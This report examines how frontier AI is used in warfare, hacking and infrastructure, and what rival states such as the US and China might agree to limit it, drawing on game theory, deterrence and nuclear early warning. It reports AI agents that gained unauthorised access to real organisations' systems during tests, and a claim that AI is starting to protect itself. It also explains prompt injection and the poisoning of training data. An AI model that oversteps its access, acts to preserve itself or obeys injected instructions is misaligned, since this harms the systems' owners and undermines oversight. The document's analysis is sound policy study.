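# Military, cyber and critical-infrastructure uses of frontier AI as grounds for regulation between states

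## Which uses of frontier AI are at issue, and what can states agree about them?

Suppose an AI agent, a program that can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, shuts down the computers of a hospital in another country. Ambulances turn back, surgeons postpone operations, and technicians trace the intrusion to a foreign company's servers. That country's government must decide whether a state or a criminal was behind the attack, or whether the agent did something nobody had ordered.

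Military and cyber uses of the most capable AI systems are one reason governments that distrust each other have begun to discuss rules for them. Armed forces use these systems to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Hackers use them to break into networks, including those of *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals, finance and communications, whose failure would quickly endanger lives or the economy. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),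 President Trump coined the term because he dislikes the word AI. The term refers to AI in general and does not imply that any system exceeds human ability.

Much of the hospital case has already happened, in separate incidents. On 26 October 2026 the University of New Mexico's hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled the day's clinic appointments after an intrusion. An extortion group took credit, though nobody had confirmed its claims when Help Net Security published *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). In November hundreds of British hospitals and doctors' surgeries could not confirm appointments or open patient information. There was no attacker that time, and Microsoft blamed a technical fault of its own, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). The two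 events look much alike from inside a ward. *Attribution* means working out who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. An AI agent makes that harder, because even a perfect trace back to a company's servers doesn't show whether any person intended the result.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task, where an older system might only have recognised faces or played chess. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, and this makes it awkward to draft a rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet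 Conference, a Beijing-based international body, defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Negotiators would have to choose between these approaches. An inspector might conceivably check a count of operations, but a developer who learns to train with fewer operations can reach the same capability below the threshold. A definition by capability tracks the danger more closely but leaves the parties to argue about how to test for it.

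A model by itself takes an input and returns an output. Developers turn it into an *AI agent* by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and to software that lets it plan, act and react to what happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies in its glossary that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". The same model can answer questions in a chat window or administer a company's servers, so the damage an agent can do depends on its passwords and permissions as well as the model's ability.

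An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can monitor or refuse users' requests. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that his company had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and had shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to use its model, Claude (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026), though he is an interested party. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off users in this way, because neither it nor its government can recall copies that people have downloaded.

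### Why one model does so many jobs

Something is *dual-use* if it serves both peaceful ends and harmful or military ones. Frontier models are unusually dual-use because of how developers train them. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, images and computer code, adjusting its weights until it has learned the patterns in that data. They then train it further by rewarding good answers, including programs that run correctly. This produces broad skills that are not tied to any occupation.

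Hacking and intelligence work draw on skills that a model also needs for ordinary office work. To write an invoicing program, a model has to keep track of what each line of code will do. To find a security flaw, it has to read somebody else's code just as carefully and find the unusual input that makes the program misbehave. Summarising intercepted messages for an intelligence service takes the same skill as summarising the minutes of a meeting. Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, has strong hacking skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and that those skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A rule that forbade companies to train models for hacking would not have covered it.

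Attackers and defenders can also use the same harmful skill. Late in July 2026 Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security firm Calif, began using an AI tool to search for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. He had his first finding within two days, according to Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026). Calif told PHP's maintainers, who published the repair 71 days later. Four days before the repair came out, Amazon recorded somebody trying to exploit the flaw, and it does not know how that person had learned of it. The same knowledge of a flaw lets maintainers repair it and lets others exploit it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that when governments restrict exports of frontier AI, the capabilities that justify the restriction are the ones their allies' defenders will need. This is probably the largest difficulty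 in writing rules about capability, and it pushes negotiators towards rules about use.

### Tool, component, actor

In the hospital case, the government's response depends on the AI's role. The AI may have been a *tool* that a state or another attacker used deliberately, a *component* of the hospital's own systems that someone attacked or that failed on its own, or an *actor* that did something nobody had ordered.

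Use as a tool is the best documented of these. On the military side, Amodei described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the US Department of War for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, though he was in a contract dispute with the department and had every reason to stress the model's usefulness. For cyber operations, the clearest evidence comes from tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. When its staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. These tests were controlled, so they show that the model can carry out such attacks but are weak evidence of how it would fare against an alert defender. For infrastructure, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that an attacker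 had used AI agents to enter the systems of at least 15 Argentine health organisations and had taken medical records from at least one. Infobae treats the attacker as a criminal, but a state could use the same method.

AI as a component gets less attention, perhaps because it can cause harm without anyone intending it. Armed forces are interested in *decision-support systems*, software that analyses information and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on these recommendations. A faulty one could then lead to a strike even though a human had signed the order. In the cyber domain, if a foreign ministry used an AI assistant to sort its mail, an attacker who hid instructions in an ordinary-looking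 message might get the assistant to forward confidential files. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the ways round current safeguards. In infrastructure, if hundreds of hospitals rented the same AI software from one supplier, a single failure could affect them all. The Microsoft failure in November was an example of a shared service going down, though it had nothing to do with AI.

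AI has also been an actor in the cyber and infrastructure domains. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into non-public files behind a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had no link to patient records, according to the Dutch publication ICT&health in *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*, so the breach was much less serious than disabling a hospital. The military example, in which an armed drone fires on a ship that no commander had told it to engage, is hypothetical. Amodei gave unreliability as one of his reasons for refusing to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons,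 which select and engage targets with no human involved.

Each role AI plays calls for a different kind of agreement. When AI is used as a tool, states can promise not to use it against hospitals. That promise does little about an AI component that fails on its own, where common testing standards would help more. It also does little about an AI agent that acts without orders, since a government can keep its promise while an agent from its territory is inside a foreign network. In that case, the other state needs a quick and credible warning.

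### What states can promise each other

The table runs from the weakest form of agreement to the strongest.

| Form of agreement | What each state undertakes | An example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To meet and exchange views | G20 summits, where leaders of large economies issue statements with no legal force |
| Incident notification | To warn others of a serious accident | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster within months |
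| Shared testing practice | To test in the same way, or to accept each other's results | UN vehicle regulations, under which many countries recognise one another's approvals of brakes and seat belts |
| Rules of conduct | To refrain from certain acts, whatever weapons it owns | The Geneva Conventions, which forbid attacks on civilian hospitals |
| Limits on capabilities | To refrain from building or keeping certain things | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapon and has no inspectors |
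| Limits with verification | To accept such limits and let others check | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |

The order roughly follows how much a state gives up. A government gives up very little by attending a meeting, but an inspector in its laboratory may see things it would rather keep secret. States need not follow this order. The Geneva Conventions, for example, bind armies whose governments do not talk to each other.

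The last two rows differ only in *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. That difference is large, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a big secret weapons programme for years, and no foreign inspector had the right to look. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed past arms and environmental treaties as models for limiting the computing power used to train an AI. On his reading, states accepted costly and intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If he is right, how far down the table governments will go on AI depends a good deal on how frightened they are of it.

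At the start of December 2026, the United States and China were near the top of the table. Their dialogue belongs to the first row and the incident channel to the second. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start on the third row. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be a rule of conduct, but, as VOA noted, no written statement from the talks contains it, so neither side has a text to hold the other to.

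*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes going much further, in stages. Governments would first track AI hardware and research and build a coalition. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, so that neither side mistakes the other's rapid advance in AI for preparation to attack. The last stage would be a verified ban on training above a set threshold, which Washington and Beijing would try out between themselves before other states joined.

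### Rules for companies and promises between states

A government can regulate AI companies at home without consulting other countries. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, places duties on developers but none on China or the US federal government. An international agreement binds states to each other. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "AI regulation", but a country can have many domestic AI rules without having joined any international agreement on AI.

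What a government can promise other states often depends on what it can make companies do, since private companies build and run most frontier models. OpenAI detected the Medicare breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said that the company emailed a public mailbox on 10 September and that the message took five more days to reach the country's cyber department, according to The Irish Times in *Could the Australian health service website hack happen in Ireland?* (2026). If the US government had promised to warn Australia within a day, it could have kept that promise only if American law or a firm arrangement with OpenAI had ensured that the company told it first. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026 and excluding military uses, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents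 and near misses.

The same goes for the rows further down. A state that agrees to shared tests needs a body with the skill to run them and access to the models. A state that accepts a limit on training needs the legal power to stop a company from exceeding it. A US state such as California cannot supply that power for a treaty that only the federal government can conclude.

Promises about a government's own conduct are the main exception, because a president can order the armed forces to keep AI away from certain decisions without any law about companies. But these promises still depend on domestic rules. According to Amodei, the Department of War said in early 2026 that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a contract, the supplier sets no limits, and an international promise would restrain the department only after the promise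 became a domestic law or order.

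## Why would a government want rules with a rival it distrusts?

Any promise to a rival costs a government some freedom of action, and a government that expects the rival to cheat needs a good reason to make one. The argument that frontier AI supplies such a reason has four premises:

1. Military and cyber uses of these systems can cause severe harm across borders.
2. No state can prevent all of that harm by itself.
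3. Some of the possible outcomes are bad for both rivals.
4. An agreement can make those outcomes less likely at a cost that both sides will accept.

Rivals can gain from cooperating even while they remain enemies and distrust each other. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about the United States and the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age. In an essay from that time, reprinted in the journal *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) proposed "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent. Suppose that each side keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes because it fears a surprise attack. If each lets the other see that no attack is under way, both can safely wait without giving up any missiles. Schelling and Morton Halperin built a book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), on this common interest. *The Future of Arms Control*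 gives the aims as making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, and cutting the costs and risks of preparing for it. It allows that the level of armament may not fall at all, so a government can want both rules with a rival and a stronger army.

The evidence for these premises is uneven in the case of AI. Harm certainly crosses borders, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed, but severe harm is still mostly a forecast, and a war that an AI system helped to start remains hypothetical.

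Whether a state can protect itself alone depends on the harm. A government can fix its hospitals' software and require staff to practise working on paper on its own. But if a Chinese developer loses control of an AI agent, or American software mistakes an exercise for an attack, the other country may bear much of the damage, and short of force it can do little by itself to make such mistakes less likely.

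Schelling's reasoning assumes that some outcomes are bad for both rivals, so it applies well to accidents but much less well to attacks. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a war that began with a software error. But when one of them breaks into the other's power grid, the intruder may gain what the victim loses.

Most of the dispute is over how much an agreement could harm a state that signs it. A telephone line between the two governments carries almost no risk, but a state that accepts a ban on training more capable models might lose a war if its rival cheats.

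### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, gave the standard explanation, which is that the steps that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. For example, a government might train a model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid. The same model can find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour can't see what the model is for, so it assumes the model is meant for attack and trains one of its own, which the first government then sees as a new threat.

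According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A fortress meets both conditions, because it is hard to storm and can't be moved across a border. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and outsiders can't tell whether a state's weapons are meant for attack or defence. Waiting is then too risky, and a state has no way to show that it means no harm. If defence has the advantage, a state that misjudges the other side has time to recover. If attack has the advantage but everyone can see who is preparing for it, peaceful states can at least recognise each other.

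It is hard to tell whether a rival's frontier AI is meant for defence or attack, since the same model can be used to repair systems or to attack them. Whether the technology benefits attack or defence more is also unsettled, and the answer may well differ between areas such as hacking and missile defence.

### A game of racing and restraint

Jervis also used a simple game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to work out when rivals cooperate. They are more likely to do so when each expects the other to cooperate, when both would gain a lot from cooperation and lose a lot from conflict, and when a side gains little by exploiting the other and loses little if exploited. A game with made-up numbers illustrates how this applies to AI.

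Two states each choose either to race, developing military AI as fast as they can, or to hold back. A state that races alone gains an advantage of *a*, and its rival loses *a*. If both race, the gains cancel. Each state that races also adds a probability *p* of an accident in which each state loses *L*. When both race, the game adds the two probabilities, which is close enough when they are small. For example, adding two 5% chances gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.75%. The table gives the average result for one state, and its numerical columns use *a* = 10 and *p* = 0.05.

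| What the two states do | Payoff to the state | *L* = 100 | *L* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | *a* − *pL* | 5 | −10 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −*a* − *pL* | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −2*pL* | −10 | −40 |

If the rival holds back, racing changes the state's payoff from 0 to *a* − *pL*. If the rival races, racing changes it from −*a* − *pL* to −2*pL*. The change is *a* − *pL* in both cases, so the state's better choice does not depend on what the rival does. When *pL* is smaller than *a*, racing is better whatever the rival does, and game theorists call it a *dominant* strategy. When *pL* is larger than *a*, holding back is dominant. With these values of *a* and *p*, the better choice changes when the loss from an accident, *L*, is 200.

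At *L* = 100, racing adds 5 to a state's own expected accident losses but gains it 10. Both states therefore race and end up with −10 each, though each would get 0 if neither raced. A state that stopped alone would fall from −10 to −15. Explaining the danger wouldn't change this, because each state already counts the losses its racing causes itself, but not those it causes its rival.

These two states need enforcement, meaning a penalty that outweighs the 5 a state gains by cheating. If inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, the penalty has to exceed 10. The threat of a renewed race can serve as the penalty if each state can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future, because a state that cheats gains 5 once and is then 10 worse off in every later round.

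At *L* = 400, the expected loss from one's own racing is 20. Neither state would race even if the other did, so they don't need inspectors, but both need to know that *L* is 400. If one government believes it is 100, that government races. The better-informed one still prefers −30 to −40, so it holds back and bears the damage. Convincing its rival would raise its payoff from −30 to 0, which gives it a selfish reason to share its accident reports and test results with an enemy.

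But the rival has reason to doubt such warnings. When *L* = 100, each government would want its rival to believe the loss is 400, because the rival would then hold back and let it proceed unopposed. A warning is convincing only if the rival can check it, for instance by running the same tests on its own models.

Some of this depends on the game's simplifying assumption that racing produces nothing of value beyond an advantage over the rival. AI that helps armies may also help economies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game without that assumption. Against a cautious opponent, a player earned 2.4 a round by developing unsafely and 1 by developing safely. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, so with no risk of disaster, both did better by racing than by both developing safely. Mutual safety gave higher payoffs only once the maximum risk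 of losing everything passed about 13%. If the real risk is below the equivalent point, the premise that a race is bad for both sides is false. The experiment also found that falling behind drives players to unsafe development, which is a problem for any agreement that would hold one side in second place.

Unlike in the illustrative game, whether a country holds back may also depend on what it expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. When the benefit of arriving first exceeds the perceived risk,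 countries are more likely to speed up. When the risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. The report therefore emphasises *common knowledge* of the danger, which means that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a model that runs over time. Two competitors choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety, both face a chance of disaster that grows with the gap. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but pausing by the leader until safety catches up can be. In between, both are equilibria, and the competitors may get stuck in a race that each would leave if it expected the other to leave too. An agreement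 might help a lot there with little policing, since it would mainly need to convince each side that the other will stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

Nobody has measured *a*, *p* or *L* for military AI, so a government can't use the models to decide whether to race. The models do show what two governments would have to disagree about to reach opposite conclusions.

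### The case for keeping a lead

Growing danger alone is a poor reason to expect restraint, because the military value that makes frontier AI dangerous also makes it worth having. In the illustrative game, *a* stands for that value, and it may grow along with *L*. A model that could disable a country's air defences makes an accident worse, but it also makes developing it first more valuable. If *a* and *L* both double, the same choice remains dominant.

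In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should refuse all limits. They expect American courts and officials to enforce a treaty at home, and members of the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that China doesn't obey it. They liken China's expected conduct to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it would benefit from a rule that slows everybody down. Inspectors would have nothing to count, in their view, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign without any visible change in a country's stock of weapons. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely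 wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.) They want the United States to deny China chips, software and skilled people, and to go "as quickly as possible".

Dodge and Hochberg's point about cheating is serious. They are describing the box in the table where one state holds back and the other races. At *L* = 100, the state that holds back gets −15, compared with −10 in an open race. If they are right about Beijing, Washington should refuse any limit it cannot check, and whether it could check one is a difficult technical question. Their argument is much weaker against rules that do little harm to one side when the other breaks them. If the United States warned China about a runaway agent and never got a warning in return, it would have lost very little.

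A lead also doesn't protect a country from its own accidents. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that AI is starting to act to protect itself. If so, it seems odd to recommend maximum speed, since haste raises *p* for everyone, including the leading country.

Military value is also a reason for secrecy. A software flaw that one state plans to exploit becomes useless once its rival learns of it and repairs it, so governments hide what their best systems can do. Fudenberg and Koh found that when competitors see each other's progress only after a delay, one that breaks a pause can build up a lead before the other responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for rivals to agree not to seek a military advantage.

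Dodge and Hochberg take the value of a lead in AI to be very large, but others are less sure. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that from 2022 to 2025 progress came without sudden jumps and China stayed only about six months behind. A rival might also steal the leading model, and it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back even against a country with better AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends counting the gains from AI over many years, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a careful country could overtake a faster one. If a lead is worth as little as this suggests, *a* is small and restraint gets easier. But if one more breakthrough would let a country dominate all the others, *a* is enormous, and a government that believes this will be very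 hard to restrain with a treaty.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough could also threaten to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on this threat. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, a much narrower idea than the Trump administration's "super intelligence".

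Hendrycks restates the reasoning with Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. Assurances that it meant no harm would not comfort its rivals, so they would want to stop the project. They could do so because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, chips from fragile supply chains, and laboratories whose security is remarkably lax. Since every government can foresee this, each has a reason not to start. In the illustrative game, the prospect of sabotage reduces *a*.

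The name of this arrangement, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The threatened actions would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. To keep this escalation ladder stable, under the proposal states would explain it to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

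*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could disrupt them. Its precedents are the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None is a very reassuring model for Washington and Beijing. In each case the saboteur faced an opponent without a nuclear arsenal that could destroy it, and the sabotage did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

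Critics have focused on the *red line*, the act that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could identify when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. A developer could approach the red line in steps that are each too small to justify sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, adds that capabilities are hard to predict and can keep improving after the main training ends. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they can't tell when the threat should apply without those inspections.

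Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line at what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and act. They also argue that a threat can deter without being precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

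The grid example is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is obvious to everyone and AI systems doing research inside a company are not. It may even count against the proposal. If a vague nuclear threat deters China from attacking American infrastructure, it should also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, which would remove the Chinese half of the mutual threat. Wildeford and Delaney draw largely the same conclusion from the nuclear policy that the first Trump administration published in 2018. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

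Sabotage also might not stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, object that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason to stop. To deter a determined government, the other side would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and MIRI expects this to pull states towards attacks on targets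 unrelated to AI.

Such threats could easily lead to the war they are supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warn that a government with poor intelligence might strike too early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a later time when AI projects have become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Only the threat of missile attack would then remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

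Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. Governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare to attack them anyway, so it is better for them to explain beforehand what would provoke an attack. Even a state that kept racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid the worst responses. This is a fair defence against the charge that deterrence creates the rivalry, but it is less convincing on early strikes, because a leader who has publicly promised to act at a certain point may find it harder to wait for better information.

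The dispute has brought advocates of threats closer to advocates of agreements than their language suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a route to such arrangements, because governments need a strong reason to open their data centres to inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably think the same inspections would give China an advantage.

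Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance, along with resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies on resilience and draws on the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike gave leaders less reason to fire early. By the same logic, a country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb a data centre, and it can begin preparing without waiting for the rival's agreement.

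## Could AI lead nuclear powers into a war that neither intended?

A government can start a nuclear war without wanting one. It might fire because it wrongly believes enemy missiles are in the air, or because it expects to lose its own missiles if it waits. AI could make both more likely, even if it never controls a launch.

*Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit orders to use nuclear weapons. A missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner, so the people involved may have only minutes to act. Nuclear powers reveal very little about their systems, so the table covers what AI could do at each step, whether or not any country has tried it.

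| Step | What AI could do | How it could fail | Does a pledge that humans decide on use cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Pick out launches in satellite and radar readings | Mistake a harmless event for a launch, or miss a real one | No |
| Warning | Combine the readings and raise an alarm | Raise a false alarm, or stay silent because an enemy corrupted its training data | No |
| Assessment | Estimate what the enemy is doing and why | Take an exercise for preparations to attack | No |
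| Advice | List options and predict the enemy's response | Leave out a good option, or make waiting look more dangerous than it is | No |
| Authorisation | Give the order in a leader's place | Order an attack that no human wanted | Yes |
| Launch | Transmit the order and assign targets | Send an order nobody gave, or garble a real one | Partly: it forbids a launch without a human decision but doesn't prevent errors in carrying one out |

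The pledge mainly affects authorisation, where it rules out a machine that fires without an order. A state that makes the pledge gives up a possible source of credibility for its nuclear threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because humans then have less control over whether it is carried out.

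But the pledge does not cover the first four steps. Suppose software detects a launch, rates it as genuine, infers an all-out attack and offers three responses. A president then picks one of them with six minutes left. The government has kept its pledge because a human decided, but the pledge made no difference if the software was wrong at the start.

### Why most alarms would be false

No warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train an AI model on missile tests and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that a model may do well in simulations but struggle in real operations.

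Even a very accurate system would give mostly false alarms, simply because real attacks are so rare. Take some made-up figures. A system makes 1,000 observations a day, wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 100,000 harmless ones, and almost never misses a real attack. It then produces 0.01 false alarms a day, or one about every 100 days. Over a century that comes to roughly 365. If the century also contains one real attack, the chance that any given alarm is real is

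1 ÷ (1 + 365) ≈ 0.27%.

An officer who hears the alarm should think it almost certainly false, even though the system classifies 99.999% of harmless observations correctly.

AI might reduce false alarms. If a better model made a tenth as many mistakes, there would be about 37 false alarms over the century, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise to 2.7%. But if the armed forces then used the same model to watch ten times as many objects, that chance would fall back to 0.27%.

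A second sensor helps much more, provided that it is independent. Suppose that ground radar also checks each satellite alarm and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. Of the 365 false alarms in a century, fewer than one would be confirmed on average, and a confirmed alarm would have about a 73% chance of being real. But if both sensors feed the same AI model, or two models trained on the same simulated attacks, an unusual event that causes a false alarm from one sensor is likely to cause one from the other. If the radar confirmed half of the false alarms, a confirmed alarm would have only a 0.5% chance of being real, yet to the officer it would look as if two independent sensors agreed. This may be the most practical danger in adding AI to warning systems, since buying one good model for everything is cheaper than maintaining two different ones.

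Cold War crews checked warnings of attack before acting on them. In November 1979 American computers displayed a huge Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the data coming from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real American attack to begin with only five missiles.

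Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch weapons. A government could therefore replace him with software and still keep a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although it would have removed the person who, in this case, judged the warning correctly.

### Fabricated and corrupted information

The figure of 0.27% assumes that an attack is equally likely on every day of the century, but the risk is higher during a crisis. The same hypothetical system has about a 1% chance of giving a false alarm each day. If a leader thinks the chance of a real attack today is also 1%, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false, and officers can no longer safely doubt it as they could in peacetime.

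Anything that makes a leader expect war therefore also makes a false alarm more convincing. A third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight could use AI to fabricate a recording of one side's generals discussing a surprise attack. If the recording raises the other leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to 5%, an alarm that day would seem about 83% likely to be real, even though the fake never touched the warning system. Intelligence officers might expose the recording within a day, but the leader might have to decide before then.

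An enemy could also corrupt the warning system. Mennesson and Harjani describe how someone who tampered with the training data might make a model ignore particular threats, and how nobody might notice until a crisis. Governments isolate these systems to protect them, but isolation also makes it harder to check that a model inside one still works properly. Suspicion of tampering could also be dangerous, because a leader who distrusts the warning system has less reason to wait when it reports no attack.

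Mennesson and Harjani also worry that AI's speed will shorten the time for human deliberation and diplomacy. AI could also lengthen that time. If software confirms a launch two minutes sooner, the leader has two more minutes to think or to telephone the other side. But each government's procedures determine whether the leader gets those minutes, and a government that fears a rival with faster systems will be tempted to use them to respond sooner. Even with enough time, tired and frightened people may accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

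### Finding missiles that have to stay hidden

A state could also become afraid because its rival has AI. Nuclear powers deter attack by hiding some of their weapons, mostly on submarines and, in Russia, China and some other countries, on trucks that move around. An enemy that fires first would still face retaliation from these hidden weapons. AI could help the enemy find them by searching underwater recordings and satellite images far faster than human analysts can.

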